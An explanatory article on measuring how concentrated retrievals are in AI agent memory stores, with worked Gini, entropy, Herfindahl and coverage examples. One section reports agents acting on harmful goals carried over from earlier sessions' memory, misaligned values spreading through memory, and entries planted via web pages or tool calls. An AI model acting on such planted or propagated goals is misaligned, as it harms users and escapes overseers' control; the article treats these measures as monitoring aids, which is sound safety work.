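# Measuring retrieval concentration in AI agent memory stores

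## What is an agent memory store, and when is its recall concentrated?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents also have a memory store, an external collection of text entries that they write to and read from across sessions. The store may grow to thousands of entries, but any one task uses only a few. Retrieval concentration is the degree to which retrievals come from a small part of the store. When it is high, a handful of entries influences much of what the agent does.

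The store exists because the language model retains nothing between sessions and works only from its prompt. One could paste the agent's whole history into the prompt, since some models now accept a million tokens (word fragments) or more, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives several reasons why this works badly. Models tend to lose track of material in the middle of a long prompt, and rereading everything at every turn takes time and money. Facts also go out of date, so an agent whose user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon needs a way to handle the old address. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories, describes persistent memory as a standard component of production-grade agents, including coding assistants, web-browsing agents and personal assistants.

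### From a note to the prompt

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey of these systems by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the simplest and most common design as a collection of independent text entries that the system searches by similarity of meaning.

An agent first writes entries to its memory store. An entry, or memory, is one item that the system can retrieve separately, and designs differ a good deal in how freely they create them. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) simulated a town of 25 characters and stored everything each character perceived, even that a refrigerator was empty. Two or three times a day, the characters also added "reflections" to the same store, which were general conclusions from entries they had just retrieved. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, by Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), adds entries far more selectively. After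 a task, a language model proposes at most one new rule for each agent in a team, and the system checks existing entries to avoid storing the same rule twice.

Next, an embedding model converts the entry's text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a new task arrives, the system forms a query, typically from the user's request or the agent's current situation, and embeds that too. It can then compare the query vector *q* with each entry vector *e* by their cosine similarity:

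cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vector for a query about a dinner booking should be close to the vector for an entry about restaurants and far from the vector for an entry about passports.

Finally, the system ranks the entries by score and copies the top *k* into the prompt, where *k* is a small fixed number. "Retrieval" here means this selection. The model cannot use the rest of the store in that step. In Amazon's cloud service for agent memory, a retrieval request contains a search query and a number named topK, according to AWS's *RetrieveMemoryRecords* reference page.

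*Memory Tax* (2026) groups retrieval mechanisms into ranking by a score, matching on keywords or filters, expanding from one entry to its linked neighbours, and keeping memory in the prompt permanently. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives its Claude models a directory of files, which the agent opens when it decides it needs them. Concentration is easiest to define when ranking returns a fixed number of entries, *k*. A permanent user profile appears in every prompt by design, so counting its appearances is of little use. For files, one can count how often the agent opens each one, but the total number of openings varies from task to task.

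### The Generative Agents scoring rule

Similarity to the query need not be the whole score. In the simulated town, Park and colleagues gave each entry a creation time and a time of last access, and ranked entries by a weighted sum:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the entry. An entry loses half its recency in about 138 game hours, or just under six days. The language model rates importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the entry is created. Its instructions give brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated "cleaning up the room" 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the query. The system rescales each of the three scores to run from 0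 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range, and gives each a weight of 1. It then adds entries in rank order until the model's context window is full, so the original rule has no fixed *k*.

In this invented example of how the parts interact, a personal assistant has three entries and receives a request to book a table for dinner. Raw values are in brackets, with ordinary hours in place of game hours.

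| Entry | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is allergic to peanuts | 2 | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.00 (8) | 0.80 (0.60) | 2.80 |
| The user liked the Thai restaurant on Mill Street | 100 | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.00 (3) | 1.00 (0.70) | 1.50 |
| The user's passport expires in March | 300 | 0.00 (0.22) | 0.60 (6) | 0.00 (0.20) | 0.60 |

The restaurant entry is the closest match to the request, but the allergy entry still scores well above it. With *k* = 1, the assistant would see only the allergy entry. The effect on later retrievals matters more for concentration. Recency is measured from an entry's last retrieval, not from when the agent wrote it, so the allergy entry resets to zero hours while the other two keep ageing. Each retrieval therefore makes an entry more likely to be retrieved again (retrieval reinforcement).

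The rule is old by the standards of the field, but Sheverev and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most retrieval-based memories still use it. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts it to coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. That version resets the recency clock when the system admits an entry, but not when the entry is only added to a prompt automatically, which should weaken the feedback. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework that uses a similar clock to determine whether the system keeps an entry. An entry's weight falls with the time since its last successful retrieval, and the system archives or removes the entry when the weight drops below a threshold.

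### Why it matters which entries come back

In Jiang and colleagues' formal description, memory affects an agent's behaviour only through the text that retrieval adds to the model's input, and the model's weights don't change. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* that "what agents retrieve, not what they store, determines what they do". They consider a mobile network in which one agent tries to save energy, another tries to keep delays short, and both consult a shared record of past settings. If retrieval favours the settings that worked, the agents rarely see the failures, which show where the safe limit lies. The agents then get a skewed sample of the past even if the store represents it accurately.

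Likewise, a goal that an agent writes down in one session can steer a later session only if the later session recalls it. An entry with a bad goal that turns up in most prompts works almost like a standing instruction. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that agents whose whole memory loads into each session often acted on a harmful goal from an earlier session's notes. When the researchers removed this memory and the later agent had to come across the goal in a file, finding it was the main bottleneck.

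Concern about this predates the experiments. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that developers will build agents that remember solutions because such agents are more useful, and that the same memory that holds the right folder for a report can hold beliefs that change what the agent in effect aims at. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives a reason to expect long-term goals to spread more readily than others, since an agent that has one has a motive to pass it on to later instances. A rare disposition could therefore become common well after the developer's pre-release tests had found nothing wrong. One countermeasure the post proposes is to watch summary statistics of the memory, such as how often something is referenced, which is close to what a concentration measure does.

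The same post calls this risk speculative and notes that nobody had yet seen a clear concrete example. A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, takes the threat more seriously but treats shared material such as codebases as the present channel and searchable vector memories as a future one. Das and colleagues did show goals passing between sessions in their experiments, but they had prompted the agents to be misaligned. Bad entries can also arrive in more ordinary ways, without a misaligned agent. *DriftGuard* cites attacks that plant entries through a single tool call or through web pages that the agent happens to read.

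Concentrated recall is not bad in itself. An assistant should recall a user's peanut allergy whenever it orders food, and it would be a worse assistant if it recalled the allergy no more often than the user's passport expiry date.

### Counting retrievals

To measure concentration one needs a log of which entries went into which prompts over a stated period. An entry's retrieval count, *n*ᵢ, is the number of times the system retrieved entry *i* in that period. If the system handled *Q* queries and retrieved *k* entries for each, it made *kQ* retrievals in all, and the entry's retrieval share is

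*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (*kQ*)

The shares of all entries add up to 1 and together form the retrieval distribution. Since an entry can appear only once in a given prompt, no share can exceed 1/*k*. Recall is least concentrated when every entry has the same share, and most concentrated when the same *k* entries fill every prompt. Real stores fall between these extremes, and no natural threshold separates spread-out recall from concentrated recall. An observer can call concentration high or low only by comparing it with some expectation of what the queries should have produced.

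The log must specify what it counts. In the system of Hao and colleagues, a search finds up to three candidates for each agent, but the agent receives at most one, and only that one matters when measuring influence. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent system that keeps two sets of counters on every record, one for when the software inserts the record without a request and another for when the agent deliberately looks it up. Such counters add little overhead, but Song and Cai (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, observe that evaluations of memory systems mostly measure task success and token consumption, and much less often how use is distributed over the stored information.

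Counts have a blind spot, because they treat every entry as a bare item. Take a customer-service agent with these three entries:

- When a customer asks for a refund, mention the premium plan first.
- When a customer reports a slow connection, suggest the premium plan.
- When a customer changes address, offer a free month of the premium plan.

The three entries cover different topics (billing, technical support and account details), but each pushes the agent towards the same aim, selling the premium plan. Retrievals split equally among them would look varied by topic but still serve that one aim. The simulated town has a harmless example. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and over the following days she invited customers, decorated a café and asked a friend for help. Notes on those events would concern guests, decorations and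 a friendship, but the events all served the aim of holding the party.

### Borrowed measures and a running example

The usual measures of concentration come from other fields. The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality, and entropy comes from the mathematical theory of communication. In work closer to agent memory, search engine researchers later used the Gini coefficient to measure whether an engine gives some documents a much better chance of being retrieved than others. Applying these measures to agent memory mostly means replacing households with entries and income with retrievals. The results need more careful interpretation, though, because many people find large income differences objectionable in themselves, while a memory system is meant to pick some entries over others.

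A small invented store makes the arithmetic easy to check by hand. It holds ten entries. Over the period in question the agent handles 50 queries with *k* = 2, which makes 100 retrievals, and the entries, from the most to the least retrieved, have these counts:

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval count | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

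## What do the Gini coefficient, entropy and top share each say about recall?

The top-*m* share is the easiest concentration measure to read. It is the fraction of all retrievals that go to the *m* most retrieved entries. In the ten-entry store, the leading entry took 40 of the 100 retrievals, so the top-1 share is 40%. The top-3 share is (40 + 20 + 12) / 100, or 72%. Retrieval counts also convert easily into a share of prompts. The agent handled 50 queries, so the leading entry appeared in 40 of 50 prompts, or 80%.

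But a top-*m* share doesn't measure how retrievals are distributed within the top *m* entries or among the rest. The top-3 share would still be 72% if the three leading entries had 24 retrievals each, and it would be the same whether the remaining 28 retrievals went to two of the other seven entries or to all seven.

*m* can be a fixed number or a percentage. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), which examines engagement on Twitter, uses the share going to the top 1% of users, and Song and Cai report the share of accesses going to the top 10% of an agent's memories. A percentage makes it easier to compare stores of different sizes. But the top 10% of a 5,000-entry store is 500 entries, which is probably more than an auditor will read, while a fixed *m* of five or ten gives a list short enough to inspect.

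### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The Lorenz curve shows every top-*m* share at once. To draw it, one sorts the entries from least to most retrieved and plots the running total of their retrieval shares against the fraction of the store counted so far. The ten-entry store gives these points:

| Least retrieved entries (% of store) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
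| Their share of retrievals (%) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The less used half of the store received 14% of the retrievals. The right-hand end of the curve shows the top shares. The least used 90% of entries received 60% of the retrievals, and the most used entry received the other 40%. If all entries had equal counts, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and it sags further below the diagonal as retrievals become more concentrated.

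The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. Here the area under the curve is 0.228 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.228) / 0.5 = 0.544.

An equivalent formula avoids the drawing. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures*, apply it to retrievability, a score that in its usual form counts how many of a large set of queries bring a document into the top results. That is much the same thing as a retrieval count. With *n* entries and counts *x*ᵢ in ascending order, the formula is

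*G* = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

For ten entries the weights in the brackets run from −9 to 9 in steps of two. The numerator is therefore

(−9 × 0) + (−7 × 2) + (−5 × 3) + (−3 × 4) + (−1 × 5) + (1 × 6) + (3 × 8) + (5 × 12) + (7 × 20) + (9 × 40) = 544

and dividing by 10 × 100 gives 0.544 again. A value of 0 means that all entries have equal counts, and a value near 1 means that one entry in a large store receives nearly everything.

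The Twitter study gives a third version, which may be the easiest to picture. It defines the Gini coefficient as the average difference between two members of the population, divided by twice the mean. The mean count in the example is 10, so a Gini coefficient of 0.544 means that two entries picked at random (possibly the same one twice) differ by about 10.9 retrievals on average.

Every entry's rank enters the formula, so the Gini coefficient responds to changes anywhere in the list. Moving one retrieval from an entry to the one ranked just above it raises the coefficient by 0.002, whether at the top or the bottom. *Propagation from Deceptive News Sources* (2018), which uses the measure on tweets, repeats a common view from economics that the coefficient is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the distribution. That makes sense for incomes, because many people have middling incomes,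 so a small difference there spans many ranks. In a memory store, most entries may have counts at or near zero, which would crowd the bottom of the ranking instead.

Entries with a count of zero belong in the calculation. Leaving out the tenth entry would lower the Gini coefficient to 0.493. If the agent wrote ten more entries and never retrieved them, the coefficient would rise to 0.772, even though the agent's prompts would not change.

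### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an observer would be about which entry a randomly chosen retrieval brought up, given the retrieval shares *p*ᵢ:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The second row of the following table gives each entry's contribution. The third row, the square of each share, is for the next measure.

| Retrieval share | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | Total |
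|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −*p* log₂ *p* | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.367 | 0.292 | 0.244 | 0.216 | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.113 | 0 | 2.56 |
| *p*² | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 0.0144 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.230 |

The total of 2.56 bits means that someone who knew the shares would need, roughly, between two and three yes-or-no questions on average to identify which entry was retrieved. Entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if all ten entries had equal shares, and 0 if one entry received every retrieval. Entropy therefore falls as concentration rises, while the Gini coefficient increases.

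Dividing entropy by its maximum gives normalised entropy, here 2.56 / 3.32 = 0.77. Biologists call this Shannon's equitability (*Diversity in Biology*, 2019). In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) ran 50 to 90 fixed queries against saved memory stores and computed normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient from the retrievals. They treated a fall in normalised entropy and a rise in the Gini coefficient as signs of concentrated selection.

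Zero counts and unstated logarithm bases can both cause trouble when calculating entropy. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) tested measures of how evenly recommender systems spread their recommendations over a catalogue. The textbook entropy formula gave no answer for any system they tried, because every system left some items out and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Leaving zero counts out of the sum solves this, since they contribute nothing. Rampisela and colleagues also could not tell which logarithm base two earlier studies had used. The base does not affect normalised entropy, but an unnormalised entropy of 2.56 in base 2 is 1.78 in natural logarithms.

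### Squared shares

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares. For the ten-entry store it is 0.230. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), an ecology paper, explains the same quantity as the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species. For the store's retrieval log, this means that two retrievals drawn at random with replacement have a 23% chance of returning the same entry. If all ten entries were used equally, the chance would be 10%.

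The index also indicates how much the agent's prompts resemble each other. From the counts, one can work out the average number of entries that two different prompts have in common:

Σ*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*Q*(*Q* − 1)) = 2,198 / 2,450 ≈ 0.90

Each prompt holds only two entries, so on average nearly half of the entries the agent recalls for one query also appear for another. With ten equally used entries, the figure would be 0.37. Gupta and colleagues track the overlap between retrieved sets separately, alongside entropy and the Gini coefficient.

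The index squares each share, so large shares count for much more than small ones. In the example, the leading entry contributes 70% of the index, while the five entries with two to six retrievals together contribute 4%. The leading entry contributes 21% of the entropy, and those five contribute 36%.

Two variants of the counts show the difference. In one, five retrievals move from the second entry to the first, so the list begins 45, 15. In the other, the entries with counts of 3 and 2 fall to zero and their five retrievals go to entries in the middle, which gives 40, 20, 12, 8, 8, 7, 5, 0, 0, 0.

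| | Original | Five retrievals move to the leading entry | Two rarely used entries drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Top-3 share | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.230 | 0.255 | 0.235 |

Both variants are more concentrated than the original. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index rises about five times as much when the leading entry gains retrievals as when the two rarely used entries drop out. Entropy and the Gini coefficient change more when those two entries drop out, with entropy falling twice as much as it does when the leading entry gains retrievals. The top-3 share does not reflect either change. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index and the top-1 share are therefore better than entropy for detecting that one entry is taking over the prompts, while entropy is better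 for detecting that an agent has stopped using the less common parts of its memory.

### Effective numbers

Entropy and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index are easier to interpret when converted to an effective number, which is the number of equally used entries that would give the same value. An entropy of 2.56 bits gives 2^*H* = 2^2.56, or about 5.9 entries. An index of 0.230 gives 1 / 0.230, or about 4.4 entries.

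The two answers differ because they belong to different points in one family, the Hill numbers. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* credits the family to Hill, an ecologist who combined the number of species in a place with their relative abundances in a single formula. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) writes it as

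*D*_q = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

where the order *q* sets how much the common species count relative to the rare ones. Putting *q* = 1 into the formula would mean dividing by zero, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches the effective number from entropy. The ten-entry store gives these values:

| Order *q* | What it amounts to | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Entries with at least one retrieval | 9 |
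| 1 | 2^*H*, from entropy | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1 / Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 4.4 |
| Infinity | 1 / top-1 share | 2.5 |

Order 0 counts an entry with 2 retrievals the same as an entry with 40, while infinite order considers only the most retrieved entry. If an agent used nine entries equally and ignored the tenth, every row would be 9, so the drop from 9 to 2.5 is a sign of uneven use. *Beyond species-area curves* notes that political scientists use the order-2 number, which they call the Laakso–Taagepera index, to measure how many parties a party system effectively has.

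If two agents have separate ten-entry stores with the same pattern of use, pooling their logs doubles the effective numbers, as it should, to 11.8 for order 1 and 8.7 for order 2. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment, calls this the replication principle and proves that every Hill number satisfies it. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.544, which is also reasonable because the pattern is the same. Normalised entropy, however, rises from 0.77 to 0.82. The pooled store looks slightly less concentrated only because it has more entries, so normalised entropy is a poor way to compare stores of different sizes.

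Some work on recommender systems uses Jain's index, which comes from computer networking. The index is the order-2 effective number divided by the number of items, so the ten-entry store scores 4.4 / 10, or about 0.44.

### When the measures disagree

In this invented comparison two agents each handle 50 queries with *k* = 2:

- Agent A has counts of 50, 11, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3.
- Agent B has counts of 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

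| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top-1 share | 50% | 20% |
| Top-3 share | 68% | 60% |
| Effective number from entropy (order 1) | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Effective number from squared shares (order 2) | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The two agents have the same Gini coefficient but very different recall patterns. Agent A recalls the same entry in all 50 prompts, along with a second entry that varies. Agent B recalls only five entries, half of its store, and none of them appears in more than 40% of prompts. Agent B is more concentrated by entropy because half of its store is unused, but Agent A is more concentrated by squared shares because one entry appears in every prompt.

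Such reversals can happen only when the Lorenz curves cross. The least used half of the entries gets 20% of retrievals in Agent A's store and none in Agent B's, so A's curve is higher at that point. The least used 90% gets 50% of retrievals in A's store and 80% in B's, so A's curve is lower there. If two stores had the same number of entries and one store's curve were below the other's everywhere between the endpoints, the Gini coefficient, entropy and squared shares would all rank them the same way, and no top-*m* share would reverse that ranking.

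Measured data show milder versions of this. Song and Cai simulated agents that wandered at random through networks of states, and counted how often each agent accessed its memory of each state. Among six kinds of network with 500 states, the kind with the lowest Gini coefficient (0.752) had a higher top-10% share (77.0%) than three kinds with higher coefficients. These coefficients differ by at most about 0.01, so the reversal matters little. A second comparison is more informative, though it rests on one run per setting. On a network where a few states have most of the connections, switching to a retrieval rule that favours frequently used states raised the Gini coefficient modestly, from 0.595 to 0.633, while the access count of the most accessed memory rose from 17 to 38 times the median.

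Rampisela and colleagues found that most of their measures ranked recommender systems in similar orders. On two of their datasets, the rank correlations between measures were at least 0.71, where 1 means the same order, apart from one measure that includes only recommended items. But the scores themselves differed widely. For one system trained on music-listening data, Jain's index was 0.13 and a rescaled entropy was 0.76. A score of 1 means perfectly even on both measures, so the same recommendations look highly concentrated by Jain's index and fairly evenly spread by entropy. A cut-off chosen for one measure therefore cannot be used for another.

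Two other systems in the same test had nearly equal Gini coefficients, 0.8848 and 0.8851. Multiplying their Jain scores by the 2,823 items in the catalogue gives effective numbers of about 227 and 244, respectively, so the system with the slightly higher Gini coefficient was the more even of the two by squared shares.

An artificial test in the same paper comes closest to the case that matters most for agents, in which an entry works like a standing instruction. Rampisela and colleagues gave 1,000 users the same ten recommendations, then gradually replaced them with items that nobody had yet received. Near the end, one of the original items was still in every user's list and almost everything else had been replaced. By then, rescaled entropy had reached 0.9 out of 1, while Jain's index was still close to 0.

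The counts at that stage explain the gap. One item had 1,000 recommendations, 9,000 items had one each, and 999 had none. The effective number is about 5,000 at order 1 but only 99 at order 2. The Gini coefficient is 0.19, which most people would take as a sign of healthy variety. The top-1 share is 10%, the highest possible with ten items per list. An auditor needs the share of lists that contain the item, which is the top-1 share multiplied by *k*, or 100% here.

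### Which entries dominate?

All of these measures depend only on the counts, not on which entry has which count. Ecologists value this property, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists it among those a diversity measure should have, meaning that the order in which the species are listed should make no difference. In an agent's memory, however, it matters which entries are retrieved most. The entry with 40 retrievals might be a user's peanut allergy or a sentence that an attacker planted through a web page, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.544 in both cases.

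Changes over time can go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose the first and ninth entries swap retrieval counts next month, so the first falls from 40 to 2 and the ninth rises from 2 to 40. The Gini coefficient, entropy and top share all stay the same, although a different memory now appears in 80% of the agent's prompts.

In a study of search engines, Sinha and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of retrievability for an old collection of 1.7 million web pages and for 6.6 million English Wikipedia articles, and got 0.5371 and 0.5380. Access was almost equally uneven in two different sets of documents. The coefficient doesn't show which documents are most retrievable, so the researchers had to compare rankings document by document to find out whether those pages were also the ones that other pages linked to most. An auditor of agent memory likewise needs the text of the most retrieved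 entries alongside the numbers, and last month's list for comparison.

The measures also treat any two entries as entirely different, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* points out for Hill numbers. If the agent stored its most-retrieved memory twice in slightly different words and each copy received 20 retrievals, the order-2 effective number would rise from 4.4 to 6.7, even though the model would be reading much the same content as often as before.

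The ranges in this table are the mathematical ones for a store of *n* entries, and retrieving several different entries per query narrows them.

| Measure | Ten-entry store | Range | Higher concentration gives | Main blind spot, besides which entries lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*m* share | 40% (*m* = 1), 72% (*m* = 3) | *m*/*n* to 1 | a higher value | Everything below rank *m*, and the split within the top *m* |
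| Gini coefficient | 0.544 | 0 to 1 − 1/*n* | a higher value | Whether one entry leads or several share the lead |
| Entropy | 2.56 bits | 0 to log₂ *n* | a lower value | One entry in every prompt, if the others vary enough |
| Normalised entropy | 0.77 | 0 to 1 | a lower value | One constant entry among varied ones, and the effect of store size |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.230 | 1/*n* to 1 | a higher value | Rarely used entries dropping out of use |
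| Effective number, order 1 | 5.9 | 1 to *n* | a lower value | One entry in every prompt, if the others vary enough |
| Effective number, order 2 | 4.4 | 1 to *n* | a lower value | Rarely used entries dropping out of use |

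## What do coverage and exposure measures add?

Coverage is the fraction of stored entries that the system retrieved at least once in the period. In the ten-entry store, only the tenth entry had no retrievals, so coverage is 90% and the never-retrieved share is 10%. Coverage equals the order-0 effective number divided by the size of the store, so it gives almost no information about which entries dominate. It instead shows how much of the store had no effect on the agent.

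A coverage figure means little without the number of queries. Fifty queries with *k* = 2 make 100 retrievals, which can reach at most 100 different entries, so coverage of a 5,000-entry store could not exceed 2%. Coverage also falls when the agent writes entries that it has not had time to use. Ten new entries would cut the example's coverage from 90% to 45%.

"Coverage" has another meaning in the literature on agent memory. *Amory* (2026) defines a "memory coverage rate" as the percentage of questions for which the top *k* memories contain all the relevant evidence. This rate measures retrieval quality, so a system could score 100% while recalling only a small part of its store, if the questions needed only that part.

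### Exposure

A retrieval count gives first place in the list the same credit as last place. Exposure gives more credit to higher places. One common weighting comes from Azzopardi and Vinay's *Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (2008), a paper on search engines. Applied to a memory store, it gives

exposure of entry *i* = Σ 1 / (rank of *i*)^β

where the sum runs over the prompts that contain the entry. With β = 0 this is the ordinary retrieval count. With β = 1 second place is worth half as much as first place.

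Agent B in the previous section recalled five entries 20 times each. Suppose one entry always came first and another always came second. With β = 1, their exposures are 20 and 10, although their retrieval counts are equal.

Exposure can also reverse the order of two entries ranked by retrieval count. In the ten-entry store, the second entry has 20 retrievals and the third has 12. Suppose the second entry was always in second place and the third always in first. If second place has half the weight of first, their exposures are 10 and 12, and the third entry moves ahead. With other weights, it may not. *T-Retrievability* (Chang, Meng and Ganguly, 2025) uses 1 / log(1 + rank), which gives second place 63% of the weight of first. The second entry's exposure is then equivalent to 12.6 first places, which puts it ahead of the third again.

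It isn't clear which weights suit an agent. Search researchers think of human readers, who rarely go far down a page of results. *Findability* (Sinha, Mall and Roy, 2023) cites an analysis of Google searches in which only 0.63% of users clicked anything below the tenth result. A language model receives all *k* entries at once. If it loses track of material in the middle of a long prompt, as Sheverev and colleagues say models tend to, the right weights might fall and then rise again down the list. With a small *k*, plain counts are probably good enough. The rank is still worth logging, because an entry that always comes second would disappear from the prompts if the developer cut *k* from 2 to 1.

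### Retrievability

A log covers only the queries that the agent received. An auditor may also want to know how easily each entry could come up if users asked other things. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008) introduced the retrievability score for this purpose in *Retrievability*. Their companion paper borrows the idea from transport planning, where accessibility might mean the number of restaurants within 400 metres of a home. A query is like a bus route, and the documents are stops along it. Documents near the start of many routes are easier to reach than those far down every route.

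The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect or generate a large set of queries to represent what users might ask.
2. Run every query through the same search system.
3. Count, for each document, how many queries bring it into the top *c* results, where *c* is a cutoff such as 10.
4. Compute the Gini coefficient of these scores over the whole collection.

The third step can give more weight to more likely queries, and it can weight results by rank instead of using a cutoff. Most studies just count results within the cutoff, partly because earlier comparisons found that these counts correlate highly with weighted scores.

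The same procedure works on a memory store with *c* set to *k*. The 50 to 90 fixed queries that Gupta and colleagues ran against saved stores are a small version of it. If the agent uses retrieval reinforcement, an auditor should run the queries on a copy of the store so the test doesn't alter later recall.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, ran five query sets through one ranking method on three collections. Four sets were artificial, and the fifth came from a 2006 log of real AOL searches. The table gives the Gini coefficients for three of the five sets.

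| Collection | Phrases chosen by grammatical pattern | Azzopardi and Vinay's frequent words and word pairs | Real AOL searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528,155 news articles | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.603 |
| 1.7 million web pages | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.654 |
| 6.6 million Wikipedia articles | 0.482 | 0.538 | 0.680 |

For the same news articles and ranking method, the real searches gave about twice the coefficient that the phrases did. The researchers attribute the higher values to the searches in the log, which were mostly for one particular known item. The coefficients for web pages and Wikipedia that were nearly equal in the previous section (middle column) are further apart with the real searches.

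The query set also changed which documents scored highly. Scores from the real searches had correlations of about 0 to 0.31 with scores from the artificial sets. Some of that mismatch may arise because the search log is older than the Wikipedia articles, which date from 2023, although the researchers kept only searches whose words all occurred in the collection. For agents, the safest test queries are probably past requests to the same agent. An auditor who has to invent queries should try more than one method.

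*From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) points out that retrievability also differs between embedding models, even when the queries stay the same. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses only the positions of the vectors to predict which items a system will have trouble retrieving, before the system handles any queries. Other entries, called hubs, have positions that cause them to be retrieved unusually often.

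### Uneven access and uneven need

A high Gini coefficient for retrievability may only mean that some documents are relevant to more queries than others. Chang and colleagues tried to remove this effect. They ran 101,093 real Bing queries over 8.8 million text passages, using five ranking systems, and found overall Gini coefficients between 0.39 and 0.47. They then sorted the queries into 5,000 groups by topic and averaged the coefficients within each group. SPLADE had the lowest overall coefficient of the five systems, 0.395, meaning its retrieval was the most even, but it had the highest average within topics, 0.306.

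An agent's log allows the same split. Suppose an assistant gets many requests about food and mostly recalls food entries. If it draws on 30 different entries, the concentration comes from the requests. If it recalls the same entry for every meal, grouping the queries by topic will show the repetition.

Findability, which Sinha and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with the related problem of entries that nobody has asked about. It scores a document only on queries to which it is relevant, taking the average of 1 / rank over those queries and counting zero when the document ranks below 100th. The researchers generated up to 50 such queries per document from its own words. On the same news collection, the Gini coefficient of findability was between 0.14 and 0.16 for three ranking methods, far below any of the retrievability figures. Most articles were easy to find for someone looking for them,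 even if general queries seldom returned them. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across documents.

Low coverage can be harmless. A passport entry that was not retrieved for a month is no cause for concern if nobody mentioned travel and the entry would rank first when somebody did. To test this, an auditor could have a language model write a few questions that each never-retrieved entry should answer, then check where the entry ranks for them.

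### Four events a log may count

An entry goes through up to four events on its way to influencing an answer.

| Event | What happens | What a high count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidacy | A first search puts the entry on a long list | Whether it survives the final ranking |
| Retrieval | The entry makes the final top *k* | Whether the model sees all of its content |
| Placement | The entry's text enters the prompt | Whether the model acts on it |
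| Use | The entry changes the answer or action | Whether the change was an improvement |

*MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants that distinguishes candidate entries from returned ones. The system finds candidates by meaning and by keyword, reranks them, filters out apparent duplicates and returns the top *k*. It increases the retrieval counter only for returned entries. The duplicate filter can remove good candidates. In a test with 220,349 stored facts, the full process put a correct memory in the top five for 51.6% of questions, compared with 56.6% for search by meaning alone, and Sun attributes the loss to the filter. A count of candidates would have included facts that never reached the final list.

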